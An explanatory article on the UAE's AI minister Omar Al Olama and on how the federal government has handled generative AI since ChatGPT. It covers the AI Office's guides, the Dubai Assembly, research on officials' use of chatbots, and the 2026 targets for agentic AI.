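# Omar Al Olama and generative AI in the UAE government after ChatGPT

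## Who is Omar Al Olama, and what was his office's job when ChatGPT appeared?

Omar Sultan Al Olama is the United Arab Emirates' Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, Digital Economy and Remote Work Applications. He became minister for artificial intelligence (AI) in October 2017, when no other country had one, and the government added the rest of the title in July 2020. He heads a federal office of the same name, usually called the AI Office. The American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The AI Office published a guide to such tools in April 2023, and Al Olama spoke at a two-day assembly about them in Dubai that October. He was still the AI minister in October 2026, when *'Minimise catastrophes': UAE's AI minister highlights dangers of autonomous arms* (Christou, 2026) reported his call for the major powers to agree on rules for AI in weapons. By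 then the government planned to hand half of federal services to AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out a task in several steps with little human direction.

Al Olama was 27 when Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister, named him AI minister in a cabinet reshuffle. According to GovInsider's *UAE appoints Minister for Artificial Intelligence*, he was deputy director of future development at the Prime Minister's Office and also ran the World Government Summit, an annual conference in Dubai. His degree is in business administration. Sheikh Mohammed said at the time that he wanted the UAE to be the country best prepared for AI.

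### ChatGPT and the words for it

ChatGPT is an example of generative AI, which produces new text, images, sound or video from patterns learned in existing data. The UAE Government's public portal defines generative AI in much the same way and contrasts it with older AI that recognises patterns or makes predictions. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, which has learned from very large amounts of text to continue and answer text. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word fragment in real writing, and a program adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve the next prediction. When a user types an instruction, called a prompt, the model adds one likely fragment after another until it has an answer. This process does not check the answer against facts, and the first version of ChatGPT could not look anything up. If a clerk asked it for the fee to renew a trade licence,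 it might give the right figure or state a wrong one just as confidently. Such a fluent but false statement is called a hallucination. Prompts carry a separate risk for a government, because whatever the clerk types goes to the company that runs the model.

### Two governments and one minister

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates. White & Case's *AI Watch Global Regulatory Tracker UAE* explains that each emirate governs itself in every matter that the constitution does not reserve to the federation. Dubai and Abu Dhabi therefore each have their own departments, digital agency and AI programmes. The country's two financial free zones, one in each of those emirates, also have their own legal frameworks.

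News reports often treat the federal and Dubai bodies as one. The table separates the relevant ones. Its last column is based on his official UAE Cabinet biography, *His Excellency Omar bin Sultan Al Olama*.

| Body | Government | Work | Al Olama's post |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Federal | National AI strategy, guidance, training | Minister in charge |
| UAE Council for Artificial Intelligence and Blockchain | Federal, with members from every emirate | Oversees delivery of the strategy | Chairman |
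| Telecommunications and Digital Government Regulatory Authority | Federal | Telecoms and, until 2026, digital government | None listed |
| Dubai Future Foundation | Dubai | Technology programmes; organised the 2023 Assembly | Trustee and deputy managing director |
| Digital Dubai (earlier Smart Dubai) | Dubai | Policy on the emirate's data, IT and cybersecurity | None listed |
| Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence | Dubai | Promotes AI in the emirate's departments | None listed |

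In Dubai, he also chairs the Dubai Chamber of Digital Economy and is vice-chair of the emirate's committee for future technology. In 2023 he also became director general of the federal Prime Minister's Office. The World Economic Forum's biographical page, *Omar Sultan Al Olama*, lists another appointment from that year that the Cabinet's biography does not, as director general of the Dubai Crown Prince's Office. By that account, he has run both offices while holding the AI portfolio.

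The confusion in the press is understandable, because Al Olama's superior, Sheikh Mohammed, is both prime minister of the federation and ruler of Dubai, and Dubai's press office publishes federal news. Even specialists make mistakes. One sentence in White & Case's tracker groups the federal AI Office and its minister with an Abu Dhabi council and describes them all as regulating AI projects in Abu Dhabi. The distinction matters most when judging results, because a Dubai Future Foundation program that trains staff at Dubai's transport authority does not represent progress at a federal ministry.

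### Strategy, training and promotion

The UAE Government's *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031* describes the office's job as brokering partnerships, especially in education and governance, and helping other ministries use AI in their own projects. The office could also pay for pilots, and it funded research on software that looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays.

Training was urgent in the UAE because around 70% of employed Emiratis work in the public sector. The strategy estimated that automation might affect almost 300,000 administrative and government jobs in the country, about 125,000 of them held by citizens, but acknowledged that this could be wrong because the estimate relied on American job descriptions. The office planned advanced courses for civil servants starting at the end of 2018, each with a final project related to the participant's job. It also aimed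 to train every official at director-general and ministerial level.

Promotion was equally part of the office's job. Reputation is the first of the strategy's eight objectives, and the headline figure of AED 335 billion (about $91 billion) in extra output is based on the assumption that every industry automates as far as the technology of the day allowed. The strategy also promised a "UAI" seal of approval for safe and ethical AI companies, but in December 2022 the AI Office still listed it as under development, along with guidelines on how federal bodies should buy AI.

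### Could the office make binding rules?

On its website, the UAE AI Office claims a "crucial role in shaping policies, strategies, and regulations". More specifically, the achievements it lists on its council's page include contributions to three laws, on personal data, cybercrime and electronic signatures. It lists contributing to these laws, not issuing them, and the data and cybercrime laws are federal decree-laws of 2021. The Cabinet, not the office, held the power to suspend existing law for experiments. Latham & Watkins' *AI in the UAE* (2025) traces that power to a 2018 decree-law, which lets the Cabinet grant temporary licences and exemptions to novel projects.

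The office issued advice under its own name. In 2024, lawyers at White & Case described its AI guidelines as non-binding. They found no specific legal obligations on developers or users of AI in the mainland UAE (the country outside the financial free zones), and no enforcement against anyone. A year later, the UAE chapter of Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2025*, written by lawyers at Bird & Bird, also reported no known enforcement.

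None of these lawyers says outright that the office lacked the power to make rules, but the most natural reading is that in November 2022 it could only propose them. Its advice may still have carried weight, because a civil servant has reasons to take seriously a guide from the minister who also runs the Prime Minister's Office, whatever the guide's legal force.

The law most relevant to the new chatbots was the one on personal data, which came into force on 2 January 2022. When staff began pasting text into ChatGPT, the law had neither detailed rules for applying it nor a working regulator to enforce it. The government had still not issued the executive regulations by mid-2026, according to Al Tamimi & Company's *UAE Establishes New Federal Authority for AI and Data*. The data office it had announced never became fully operational, according to Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority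 for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026).

On 14 June 2026, Sheikh Mohammed moved the AI Office's functions into a new Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority, which reports to the Cabinet and has Al Olama as chairman. According to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority*, its powers include proposing legislation, setting standards for data and AI, and ensuring that federal entities comply. The last power goes beyond advice, at least inside the government. Al Tamimi & Company's lawyers considered it an open question whether the authority can make or enforce rules for anyone else, and noted that the UAE still had no standalone federal AI law.

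### Guidance already on the shelf

The AI Office had been publishing for years before ChatGPT. The government announced the vision behind the national strategy in October 2017, according to the OECD, and the Cabinet adopted the strategy in April 2019. A general AI Guide from 2018 explains types of AI and lists uses already running in the UAE.

The Deepfake Guide followed in 2021. A deepfake is a synthetic video, image or recording that makes a real person appear to say or do something they did not, so the guide covered generative AI before the term was common. According to ITU's *U4SSC Case study Dubai, United Arab Emirates*, the guide defines the problem, sets out protective measures and explains how to report a fake to the authorities.

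The most substantial document was the UAE AI Office's ethics guide, *AI Ethics* (2022). Its cover is dated December 2022, days or weeks after ChatGPT's release, but much of the thinking is clearly older. One footnote cites an online dictionary consulted in October 2018. The federal guide descends from a Dubai one, which makes the two easy to confuse. Its opening sentences match those of Smart Dubai's toolkit, *Artificial Intelligence Principles & Ethics*, almost word for word, and ITU records that the federal office worked with a Dubai AI lab and drew on the emirate's guidelines.

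The ethics guide has eight principles, including fairness, accountability, transparency and privacy. It applies only to AI systems that make or inform significant decisions, meaning decisions that could seriously affect a person or society. Under the accountability principle, responsibility for a system's results lies with the people who design and deploy it, never with the system, and people should be able to challenge significant decisions. For "critical" decisions, such as a criminal verdict, the office recommends an external audit.

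That scope suits a system that screens job applicants or flags travellers at a border, but it fits a general writing tool badly. The guide's example of a government chatbot picks from pre-written replies, so it is not AI by the office's definition. An official deciding in January 2023 whether to paste a citizen's complaint into ChatGPT would have had to work out an answer from the general principle on privacy.

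Compliance was voluntary. The office called the guidelines "non-binding" and "non-mandatory" and disclaimed responsibility for their misuse. It also offered organisations the UAE AI Office's *AI System Ethics Self-Assessment Tool*, a questionnaire for rating their own systems, and told them that nobody would audit or check the answers for the time being.

### From November 2022 to the end of 2023

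- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- December 2022: cover date of the federal AI ethics guide.
- February 2023: a cabinet reshuffle makes Al Olama director general of the Prime Minister's Office. He keeps the AI portfolio.
- April 2023: the AI Office publishes "100 Practical Applications and Use Cases of Generative AI", the 2023 guide.
- September 2023: a companion guide on generative AI in the media appears. The same month the Dubai International Financial Centre, one of the two financial free zones, amends its data-protection rules to cover autonomous systems, generative AI included.
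- 11 and 12 October 2023: the Dubai Future Foundation holds the Dubai Assembly for Generative AI, and Al Olama speaks there.
- During 2023: the AI Office also issues a guideline on adopting AI in government services, and Al Olama joins the United Nations' advisory body on AI.

The AI Office published three guides in the thirteen months after ChatGPT's release, starting with the ethics guide's successor in April. All three were advisory, but the free zone's amendment is binding. Anyone who operates such a system there must tell users when it processes their personal data, and the system may process that data only for purposes that humans have set or approved.

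### How far to trust the record

Most of what the public knows about these initiatives comes from the government that ran them or from the UAE press. For news coverage of the 2023 guide, the government portal refers readers to WAM, the state news agency. A release of this kind is good evidence that an official announced something on a given day, but much weaker evidence that it was finished and almost no evidence of whether it worked. The same limits apply to the announcements of the "UAI" seal and the data office.

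The dates also need checking. ITU dates the ethics guide to 2023, but the guide's cover has a different date. According to the Chambers and Partners chapter, the Cabinet adopted the 2031 strategy in 2019, and the government launched an "updated" strategy in 2023 with the same end date and nearly the same name.

The law firms are the best outside check available, and they reported awkward facts such as the missing data regulations. But they also advise companies that do business in the UAE, and they examined legal texts. They did not study whether a ministry answered the public faster or more accurately with a chatbot, and independent evaluations of that are scarce. Court records are unlikely to show this either, since most judgments from UAE courts outside the free zones are not public.

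## What does the 2023 guide to generative AI tell its readers to do?

The UAE government's *100 Practical Applications and Use Cases of Generative AI* (2023) consists mostly of ready-made prompts for readers to copy, after eleven pages of preface, explanation and warnings. The AI Office launched the guide on 30 April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Al Olama signed the preface, where he presents the guide as a response to the rapid spread of ChatGPT, which gained over a million users in its first five days and had 100 million by January 2023. He names education, healthcare, media and advanced sciences as fields where the UAE wants to find the best uses for the technology, and he expects it to improve business productivity and quality of life. He promises readers model prompts and help with protecting their data. He does not mention civil servants as users.

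### The hundred items

| Items | Subject | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | What ChatGPT is; GPT-3 compared with GPT-4 | 2 |
| 3–11 | Techniques for using ChatGPT | 9 |
| 12–26 | Prompts for new businesses | 15 |
| 27–41 | Prompts for students | 15 |
| 42–56 | Prompts for graduates, job seekers and new staff | 15 |
| 57–71 | Prompts for employees | 15 |
| 72–75 | Midjourney, which makes images from a description | 4 |
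| 76–100 | Other tools | 25 |

The guide is less varied than its title suggests. In *UAE 'leading by example' with launch of generative AI guide*, the law firm Pinsent Masons counted 27 applications and platforms in the guide's 119 pages. The policy consultancy Access Partnership took the title more literally and wrote in *UAE Launches Generative AI Guide* that the guide describes 100 AI platforms. Three of the four Midjourney items are sample pictures, such as a falcon catching a fish, with the text that produced them.

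The core of the guide is sixty prompts, each with a short introduction and a text with blanks to fill in. A shop owner can ask for advice on cash flow (item 12), a student for a study timetable (item 30), and a job seeker for a mock interview with feedback (item 42). An employee can ask for tasks to be sorted by urgency and importance and fitted into the working day (item 58). The other tools include a video maker with virtual presenters, a meeting recorder and a recipe generator.

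### A recipe for a prompt

Item 3 sets out five parts for a good prompt. Suppose a clerk wants to tell shopkeepers that the deadline for renewing a trade licence has moved. Following the recipe, the clerk might write:

| Part | The guide's instruction | The clerk's version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Have ChatGPT disregard earlier conversations | "Ignore everything we discussed before." |
| 2 | Give it a clear goal and the role of an expert | "You are a public information officer who writes letters that people understand at first reading." |
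| 3 | Set a specific task | "Write a letter telling shopkeepers that the renewal deadline has moved from 1 March to 1 April." |
| 4 | Add conditions | "Use at most 150 words and no legal terms. Do not add any fee or date that I have not given you." |
| 5 | Ask whether it has understood | "Is all of this clear? Ask me about anything that is not." |

The middle three parts matter most. Specifying the reader, task and length leaves the model fewer plausible ways to go wrong. The ban on new fees and dates addresses the clerk's biggest risk, though the model may still add some.

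The opening instruction is less effective than starting a new conversation, because the model still processes the earlier messages. The closing question may lead the model to produce a useful question of its own, but a plain "yes" proves very little, since the model generates that reply in the same way as any other.

The guide's own prompts rarely follow its recipe. None of the sixty begins by telling ChatGPT to disregard earlier conversations or ends by checking that it has understood. Many describe the user ("As a small business owner") but don't give ChatGPT a role. Item 69 is just one question about how to improve one's critical thinking.

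### The warnings at the front

The UAE government's guide is sound on reliability. The AI Office warns that output may be wrong, outdated, biased or manipulated, and that subtle bias is hard to spot. It explains that a text can be grammatical and still false, which is a fair description of hallucination, although the word does not appear. It also calls human supervision "crucial". The ten recommendations that follow include verifying information, consulting experts or colleagues, and evaluating an answer carefully before an important decision. However, Item 1 partly undermines this advice by describing ChatGPT as capable of "accurate and contextually appropriate responses".

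The privacy page is less useful. There the office defines data privacy, gives reasons for it, such as preventing identity theft, and urges organisations to be open about how they use data. Almost all of this concerns organisations that collect data, but readers need to know what they can type into a chatbot. The office doesn't mention any UAE law, though the personal data law had been in force for more than a year, and it never lists what to keep out of a prompt. It comes closest to an instruction five pages later, when it asks users to respect the privacy and intellectual property of others.

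The office acknowledges that most software mainly supports English and other foreign languages, although more than 420 million people speak Arabic. Arabic is also hard to model because of its vocalisation and the way its word forms depend on context. The guide links to an announcement of Noor, an Arabic model from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. Users should therefore check Arabic answers more carefully than English ones, but the guide does not tell them to.

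On another page, the office warns that AI platforms may close, merge or change owners, but it doesn't advise readers who rely on a small start-up's tool to keep copies or have an alternative. It then turns to market news and cites $86.9 billion in revenue for the generative AI market in 2022, a figure that appears to be the research firm's estimate for AI as a whole. A further page covers unequal access between countries, the need for computing power and interruptions for maintenance.

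The last page before the numbered items covers reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that OpenAI used in training ChatGPT. People rate a model's answers, and a program adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they rated highly. The office recommends the method where success is hard to define, as in creative work, and credits it with "ensuring" that AI systems align with human values and preferences. That claim is too strong, because the training pushes a model towards answers that its raters liked, and raters can like a fluent answer that is wrong. The page does not discuss whose values the ratings represent. It also does not connect the method to ChatGPT, so a beginner would not learn that it helped shape the chatbot in the rest of the guide.

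### What the launch release promised

The AI Office's release, which the business news site Zawya published in full, describes a guide rather different from the actual one. Here are the release's main claims beside what the guide contains.

| Claim in the release | What the guide contains |
|---|---|
| It is a resource for government entities | No chapter or prompt for them |
| It demonstrates how AI can inform the public about government services and simplify them | Nothing |
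| It covers automated replies to customer enquiries | A phrase on scripting customer-service dialogues, and item 86, a business assistant called Cody that answers enquiries |
| It covers analysis of customer feedback to improve policy | Nothing; the closest is item 87, a spreadsheet tool that automates data analysis |
| It presents tasks that help develop healthcare, education and transport services | Many prompts for students; no healthcare or transport task |
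| It covers virtual tutors and help for teachers | An English tutor and other study aids; no full prompt for a teacher preparing lessons or quizzes |

Civil servants, like other employees, could use the guide's prompts to summarise emails, write speeches or define a project's scope, so a government entity could give the guide to its staff for those tasks. The guide does not describe the public-service uses or explain how to set one up.

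The release's description of the guide still spread. Kamel's *UAE launches guide on adopting AI technology in key sectors*, in The National, introduced it as a guide for government entities and repeated the passage on customer enquiries. Al Arabiya's *UAE launches Generative AI guide to facilitate adoption of AI technology* (2023) took the same description from the state news agency. ITU's case study of Dubai later used the phrase "valuable resource for government entities", and the UAE government portal's page *Artificial intelligence in government policies* contains a similar claim.

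Pinsent Masons gave a description closer to the guide's text, saying it would help new businesses, students, job seekers and new employees. Barkha Doshi, a lawyer at the firm, praised the government for both regulating technology and adopting it. The guide imposes no rules, so it doesn't support her praise for regulation. Doshi also thought the speed of AI adoption made oversight and governance more critical. Neither the firm nor Kamel reported whether the guide had helped anyone.

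### When the prompts meet the warnings

Item 70 of the UAE government's guide is for employees who have received an email and aren't sure what to do next. It tells them to paste the whole message into ChatGPT and ask for a summary and the action required. It includes no warning about what the email might contain. A message to a ministry might include someone's identity number, medical history or complaint about a named official, and pasting it in sends all of that to OpenAI without the sender's agreement. By the definition on the guide's privacy page, this could well be an unauthorised disclosure.

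Other items raise the same problem less obviously. Item 50 calls for an email recipient's name and address, and item 65 for a list of professional contacts. Item 89 recommends a service that records and transcribes meetings. Anyone could use these sensibly with invented names or harmless content, but a beginner would need to be told that.

Items 33 and 34 ask ChatGPT for academic sources on a topic and for quotations by a named person. These were close to the worst questions to ask ChatGPT in early 2023 without a search tool. References follow a regular form (author, title, journal, year), so a model can produce a convincing one for an article that doesn't exist. It can also make up a quotation by imitating a famous person's style, without any record of the person's words. The introduction to item 34 says the system will "extract" quotes, as though it were looking them up.

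The general advice to verify sources covers this, but it appears at the front of the guide, dozens of pages earlier, and neither item repeats it. The guide also includes better tools for the task. Item 5 introduces a browser extension that adds web results to a prompt, and item 94 describes Talk to Books, a Google service that searches a library of books and returns passages from them. A cross-reference from item 34 to item 94 would have fixed much of the problem.

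### What a ministry would have had to add

A ministry that gave the guide to its staff in May 2023 would still have needed its own rules. The most urgent was a list of what employees could not enter into a public chatbot, with an approved alternative for confidential work. The next was a rule that someone must check each answer before it reached the public and take responsibility if it was wrong. The office's earlier ethics guide covered this accountability only for significant decisions.

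The guide does not mention keeping records of how officials use chatbots. If a citizen disputes a letter months later, the ministry needs to know whether an official used a chatbot, what the official asked it and what a human changed afterwards. A ministry that writes to the public in Arabic would also have had to test the tools in Arabic, given the office's own warning.

Some working rules for buying AI followed the guide. In January 2024, the UAE Ministry of Finance and Al Olama's office held a workshop on guidelines for AI purchases, according to the ministry's *Ministry of Finance Holds Workshop on Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Procurements* (2024). It covered criteria for selecting AI in ministry projects, the role of consultants, and a step-by-step manual for purchasing decisions. Such guidelines help a department choose a product, which is different from an employee opening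 a free chatbot.

The guide has merits as an introduction for the general public, even if its release presented it as a manual for ministries. The office produced it when few people had used these tools for more than a few months, and it already included GPT-4, which OpenAI had released only in March. Its fill-in-the-blank prompts suit people who would not know where to begin, and most involve nothing more sensitive than a marketing plan or an essay outline. The main warnings come before the first prompt, and the guide was probably a decent start for a student or shopkeeper who read them.

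### The guideline for government services

The AI Office already had a document that matches the launch release much better. ITU dates the UAE government's *AI Adoption Guideline in Government Services* to 2023, and the office appears to have posted the Arabic edition, *دليل تبني الذكاء الاصطناعي في الخدمات الحكومية*, on its website that March. If so, the guideline came out a month before the generative AI guide, although it can look like the official sequel to that more general introduction.

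The guideline is for the UAE government and any agency that delivers public services. It discusses chatbots, and under the heading "Citizen Pulse" it proposes using software to gather people's views from social media, subject to privacy controls. Those are two of the uses the April release attributed to the other guide. Perhaps whoever wrote the release had both documents in mind.

It takes a government entity through four stages:

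1. **Discovery.** Staff collect possible uses of AI and rank them by value and feasibility, including whether suitable data exist and whether the public would accept the result.
2. **Initiation.** The entity writes a plan and business case, decides what success would look like, and sets points at which managers can stop or continue.
3. **Execution.** A team prepares the data, builds and compares models, and tests them against agreed criteria. It documents the data, code and results so that others can trace how the system works.
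4. **Operations.** The entity monitors accuracy, use and value after launch, supplies new data, and checks that the system follows national ethical principles.

The office advises launching the first uses early, at roughly three-month intervals, while the entity is still building its data systems. An accompanying maturity model lets entities rate themselves from "Explorer" to "Transformer" in six areas, including data, people and governance.

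Its safeguards are more concrete than those of the April guide. It tells entities to set up governance committees, use representative data, protect systems against tampering, and design models so that people can explain the results. It also tells them to avoid models that expose personal data unless there is consent or a public interest tied to the aims of a government service, though the public-interest exception could cover many government projects. The conclusion also says that AI already influences bail and visa decisions, but doesn't discuss whether it should.

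The guideline does not mention generative AI. It is written for an entity that is developing a system with a budget, a project team and its own data. A clerk who pastes an email into ChatGPT has none of these and goes through none of the four stages. So in the spring of 2023 the office had a process for official AI projects and a prompt book for public chatbots, but little to govern officials' use of them at work.

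### From the media guide to May 2026

The next guide did not fill that gap. The AI Office wrote it with the Dubai Media Council and unveiled it at the Arab Media Forum, according to Dubai Media Office's *Unique guide to generative AI applications in media*. The contents list of the Arabic edition, the UAE government's *100 تطبيق واستخدام عملي للذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي في الإعلام* (2023), is dated September and repeats the April guide's introductory headings, from data privacy to human feedback. It adds a set of uses for journalists and other content creators.

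The tone is more promotional. In a foreword to its English edition, the UAE government's *100 Practical Applications and Use Cases of Generative AI in Media* says that people elsewhere are "busy discussing job losses" while the UAE is "focusing on the positive side". Dubai Media Office's *Omar Sultan Al Olama urges media to harness the potential* reports that Al Olama told the forum AI was helping productivity by about 50% for most people. That was a very large claim to make less than a year after ChatGPT's release.

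The office has since worked with OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, on a guide for policymakers and heads of institutions, according to Zawya's *UAE AI Office partners with OpenAI to launch Arabic AI Leadership Guide*. Middle East AI News' *UAE AI Office launches AI leadership guide* reports that its five principles include setting measurable goals and building the technical and human infrastructure needed. In 2023 the office had assured readers that its guide favoured no company, which is harder to do when publishing jointly with one of the main suppliers.

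The office published "Leading Generative AI Applications" on 10 May 2026, about a month before the new federal authority took over its functions. Aletihad's *UAE AI Office launches 'Guide to Leading Generative AI Applications'* (2026), a state news agency report, lists 19 major use cases, practical examples, advice on responsible use and recommendations for choosing tools. The guide's intended readers include government entities, companies, developers and students. Its sample uses (images and video, translation, music) are almost the same as those in the 2023 release.

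The public had changed much more than that list had. The newsletter Middle East AI News cites a Microsoft estimate that 70.1% of working-age people in the UAE now use generative AI, so an introduction to chatbots would have had little point. Choosing among them was the harder problem. Experts interviewed in *UAE's new tech guide will accelerate safe, effective GenAI adoption* (Alobthani, 2026) considered the 2026 guide useful for deciding which tools to trust. The same newspaper had carried the launch announcement four days earlier, and the 2023 release is a reason to be careful with official descriptions of such guides. The government portal's list of publications, UAE government's *AI resources*, offers the 2023 guide, with its comparison of GPT-3 and GPT-4, but not the 2026 one.

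## What did the Dubai Assembly launch, and how far has generative AI entered public services?

The Dubai Assembly for Generative AI, held on 11 and 12 October 2023, launched an alliance of technology companies and a digital assistant for the city called "Dubai AI". At the time, public bodies in the UAE had little more than small experiments with generative AI. By May 2026 the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs was running about 140 AI agents, and in November the federal government announced an agent for the public, due to start in March 2027.

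### Two days at the Museum of the Future

The Dubai Future Foundation organised the Assembly under the patronage of Dubai's crown prince, Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed. It was therefore a Dubai government event rather than one run by Al Olama's federal office, though he was also the foundation's deputy managing director. He was one of more than 70 speakers, and his keynote called for a new approach to how countries govern AI.

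On the opening day, the Dubai Future Foundation put attendance at over 1,800. Its outcomes report, *Dubai Assembly for Generative AI*, gives a figure of more than 2,200, which may include people who arrived later. The opening-day account describes a mix of officials, technology executives, experts and academics, while the outcomes report lists all attendees under "AI and emerging tech industries", so neither shows how many worked for a government.

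The companies are easier to identify, since Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed heralds ‘new era for humanity’* lists Microsoft, Meta, IBM, SAP and Nokia, and the consultancies PwC, Deloitte and McKinsey. Consultancies and technology firms ran 30 workshops and private sessions. Several sell AI to governments or advise governments on buying it, and the foundation passed on their forecasts without comment. McKinsey's AI arm expected banks to gain up to $400 billion. PwC expected generative AI to carry out everyday tasks, such as booking flights, on a large scale within 18 to 20 months, or by mid-2025. None of the figures in the outcomes report concerns a public service.

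The foundation's chief executive, Khalfan Belhoul, brought a robot dog on stage and went further than the consultants, telling the audience that by 2050 people might live forever as "computerized brains".

### An alliance without named members

Belhoul also announced the Dubai Generative AI Alliance, whose purpose differs between official accounts. At the launch, the foundation described it as a way for technology companies to work on government problems through pilots in AI, the metaverse and Web3 (internet services built on blockchains). According to the outcomes report, the alliance is meant to help Dubai "pioneer the regulation and adoption" of generative AI. The Dubai Media Office's summary gives it a leading role in AI governance.

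Running pilots and shaping rules can create a conflict of interest, because a company that hopes to sell its chatbot to a Dubai department has a stake in what the rules for chatbots require. At the launch that October, the foundation named no members and no first pilot, and Belhoul was still inviting companies to join.

Digital Dubai, the emirate's digital agency, described its "Dubai AI" product as a "digital city concierge" powered by generative AI, which would offer residents and visitors information and services in health, business, education and entertainment. The official accounts use "launched" and "announced" almost interchangeably, but they describe everything the product does in the future tense. They also leave open whether it would complete a transaction, such as registering a child for school, or only explain how to do so, which is a much easier task.

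### Training, start-ups and a water bill

The Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence, which promotes AI in the emirate's departments, aimed to train 1,000 government employees from more than 30 entities, according to Dubai Protocol's *Hamdan bin Mohammed meets with AI experts at DCAI accelerator programme* (2023). This was a goal in a news release from the week before the Assembly, with no completion date or course description, so it is not evidence that anyone had been trained.

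The centre's accelerator chose 30 start-ups out of 615 applicants from 55 countries to spend eight weeks with Dubai government entities, developing tools for government services and for media and communications. By 5 October they were in the final stage. The release came too early to include how many of the 30 tools a department bought and kept using, which would be a more useful measure of the effect on public services than the number of start-ups.

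The Dubai Electricity and Water Authority moved sooner than either. In February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release, it said it would use the chatbot to improve its services, according to Inquirer Technology's *Government services are starting to improve with ChatGPT* (2023). Despite its headline, the article, published in August, still described the utility's project as an intention and gave no figures on customers served or questions answered.

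The same article describes a smaller federal tool that does seem to have been in use. The telecoms regulator put a "Name Ideas" page on its website, where owners of new businesses describe what the business does and get suggestions for available web addresses in English and Arabic. This is a sensible job for a language model because a dull suggestion harms nobody and a program can check availability against the register, whereas a wrong answer about a disputed water bill could do harm and couldn't be checked this way.

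### Twenty officials who already used ChatGPT

For *Navigating the integration of ChatGPT in UAE's government sector*, published in the journal *Digital Transformation and Society*, Ghada Goher (2025) interviewed 20 people about their views of ChatGPT. She describes them as high-level UAE government authorities.

She chose participants for their experience, a method called purposive sampling. They needed two years with ChatGPT or other generative AI and more than five years of technical IT work in the public sector. She included only those who said they were using ChatGPT in their government jobs, which excluded officials whose departments had blocked it. The two-year requirement is a little odd because the article's copyright date is 2024, when ChatGPT was at most about two years old. Most participants probably qualified through other tools or because their experience was counted generously.

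The participants saw benefits in communication, decision-making, answering the public, translation and round-the-clock service. One said a city transport body had put ChatGPT on its website for a limited period to answer questions about bus times, route changes and fares, and that this took work off the call centre. Another recalled a customer-service pilot in which the tool struggled with complex queries and gave inconsistent answers. So some public bodies had moved from announcements to trials, though Goher does not name them and gives no call volumes or error rates.

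But participants also worried about privacy, biased or messy data, unclear responsibility for mistakes, and weak governance. A participant with a legal role feared that an adviser might pass on inaccurate legal advice from the chatbot. Some of the suggested remedies were less convincing. One official thought that continuous improvement would teach the model to avoid sensitive topics, so that staff could ask for help without compromising their data. That wouldn't protect the data, because a confidential prompt reaches the company's servers before the model can refuse it.

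To check her analysis, Goher had a second researcher sort the answers into categories independently. She measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The two readers scored a kappa of 0.63 across 18 categories, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. That is a respectable score. It shows that they understood the interviews in much the same way, but not whether the call centre got quieter.

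That would require the centre's records from before and during the trial, preferably alongside those of a similar service without a chatbot. Goher collected no service data and interviewed nobody as a member of the public. Her discussion still credits ChatGPT with a capability "not just to meet but surpass citizen expectations", which interviews with twenty users inside government can't establish. She is more careful in her section on limitations, where she warns of biased or incomplete answers, advises against generalising, and suggests that later researchers use surveys and documents and talk to lower-level staff.

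### The federal target of April 2026

The federal government's next plan was far larger than these pilots. On 23 April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed, the prime minister, announced that AI agents would take over much of the government's work within two years (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*). He described the role of these systems, usually called "agentic AI", as "autonomous execution and decision-making".

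Al Olama does not lead the programme. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a vice president and the chairman of the Presidential Court, oversees it, and Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, chairs the taskforce. Aletihad's *UAE leadership's vision positions country as world's leading government in Agentic AI* (2026) reports how Al Gergawi divided the work in May:

| Track | Leader | Goal |
|---|---|---|
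| Training | Ohood Al Roumi | 80,000 federal employees trained as experts in agentic AI |
| AI technologies and data | Omar Al Olama | Procedures for adopting agents, approved systems, secure infrastructure |
| Operations | Maryam Al Hammadi | Half of institutional operations moved to agents |
| Strategy and governance | Huda Al Hashimi | Complex decisions made ten times faster |
| Government services | Mohammed bin Taliah | Half of government services moved to agents |

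Al Olama is thus responsible for the systems that the other tracks need, while another official answers for the services themselves.

Some of the goals are hard to take literally. The training track is meant to give 80,000 employees the productive capacity of 800,000. The strategy track's target is a 100% improvement in the accuracy and quality of decisions. If accuracy means the share of decisions that are right, it can double only if officials now get at least half of them wrong.

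### Half of what?

The meaning of the 50% target has changed several times. Sheikh Mohammed spoke of half of government "sectors and services", and the project description issued with his speech added operations. The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* (2026) mentioned only services. By June, Al Gergawi was applying the target to federal operations, procedures and services, according to Sharjah24's *UAE targets 50% adoption of agentic AI across government by 2028* (2026). In mid-October, Al Olama described it as half of federal services in the coming two years, which, taken literally, moves the deadline from April to October 2028.

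The April announcement includes no method for counting converted services, and the choice of method can greatly change the result. A hypothetical ministry might have 100 services, ten of which receive 90% of all applications. If it gave agents 50 of the less-used services, it would convert half of its services but under 6% of its applications, assuming applications are spread evenly among the less-used ones. If it converted five busy services instead, agents could handle close to half of its applications, but it would report only 5% of services converted. Someone also has to decide whether a service counts when an agent fills in the form but an official still makes the decision.

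The people counting will have reasons to count generously. Sheikh Mohammed said the government would judge ministers and directors general on their ability to adopt the change and how quickly they did so, and the training track ties courses to promotions and appointments. This pressure may well speed up slow departments, but it rewards ministers for converting services, not for checking whether the public got better ones.

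### What existed by November

Three weeks after the announcement, Al Gergawi's team was still "identifying the requirements and mechanisms needed", according to Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* (2026). On 20 May he said the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs had about 140 agents on a platform called GovAI. This is the firmest official figure for agents in use, but he did not break it down by task, so it does not distinguish agents that schedule meetings from those that draft policy.

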